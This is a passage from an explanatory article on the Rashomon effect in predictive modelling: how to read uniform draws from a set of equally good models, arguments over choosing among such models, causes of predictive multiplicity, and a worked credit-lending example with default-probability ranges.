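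The share of uniform draws with some property is therefore not the probability that the property is true. For example, the intensive-care curve jumped down in about 70% of sampled models, but that doesn't mean the true curve has a 70% chance of jumping down. We can convert the share to a posterior probability because, for any weighted sum of the parameters, the standard deviation over uniform draws is √(2nε/(d+2)) times the posterior standard deviation. With 20 parameters, 10,000 cases and ε = 0.01, this ratio is 3.0, so if the sum has a given sign in 70% of uniform draws, the posterior probability of that sign is about 94%. With 1,000 cases, the ratio is close to 1 and the probability is about 69%.

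Uniform draws rarely include the models that are extreme for a given applicant either, as the German Credit example showed. The range formula is better for finding those extremes, and drawing from the Gaussian is better for finding plausible models.

### Freedom to choose, or a reason to suspend judgment?

Many researchers treat a large Rashomon set as an opportunity to choose the simplest or fairest of several models that predict equally well. Others see it as a warning. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) adopts a definition of the Rashomon effect that includes "the absence of evidence to elevate one above others", and without such evidence it is hard to justify believing any single model's account of the data. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) adds that an arbitrary choice between models can harm individuals, for example by restricting a student's educational opportunities without good reason.

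These positions conflict less than they seem to, because one can use a model without believing it. The lender can deploy a score that leaves out card debt even though, with 1,000 applicants, her data are evidence that card debt helps predict default (provided the logistic model is roughly right).

Averaging the models doesn't settle what to believe either. Breiman suggested combining many good models into one, but Fisher and colleagues point out that there may be many equally good combinations, so we would still have to choose among them. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) suggests that when models fit the observed data equally well but process the information differently, deeper engagement with the subject matter may give reasons beyond the data to prefer one.

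More data help with only some of the reasons why many models fit about equally well. In *Why are there many equally good models?*, Parikh (2026) separates these into statistical causes, such as small samples and noise, structural causes, such as unobserved variables that make the parameters impossible to identify, and procedural causes. A larger sample shrinks the confidence region if the cause is statistical, but data on more applicants will not reveal the separate weights of two features if one is an exact copy of the other.

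In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue that if equally accurate models give highly conflicting predictions for someone, those models can't make a reliable prediction for that person. On their reading, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific persons as well as overall. They recommend telling the organisations that use a system about such conflicts. Lockfisch and colleagues similarly suggest that a group of models should abstain when its members disagree too much, and leave the case to an expert. Agreement is weaker evidence that a prediction is reliable than disagreement is that it's unreliable, because all 50 networks in their experiments sometimes made the same mistake.

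The lender should hesitate over an applicant when the models that her data support lead to different decisions. She approves people whose probability of default is at most 45%. For an applicant 5 units above average on both features, the predicted probability ranges from 56% to 76% over her ellipse and from 64% to 70% over the 95% interval, so she would reject the application under every model in either set. For someone 5 units above average on credit use and 5 below on card debt, the ranges are 21% to 82% and 42% to 63%. Even the models that her data support disagree about this person, so her choice of model would in effect decide the application. With data on 10,000 applicants and the same best model, the 95% interval would narrow to between 49% and 56%, and she would reject this person under every supported model. The range over her ellipse would still be 21% to 82%, because her tolerance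 doesn't depend on how much data she has.
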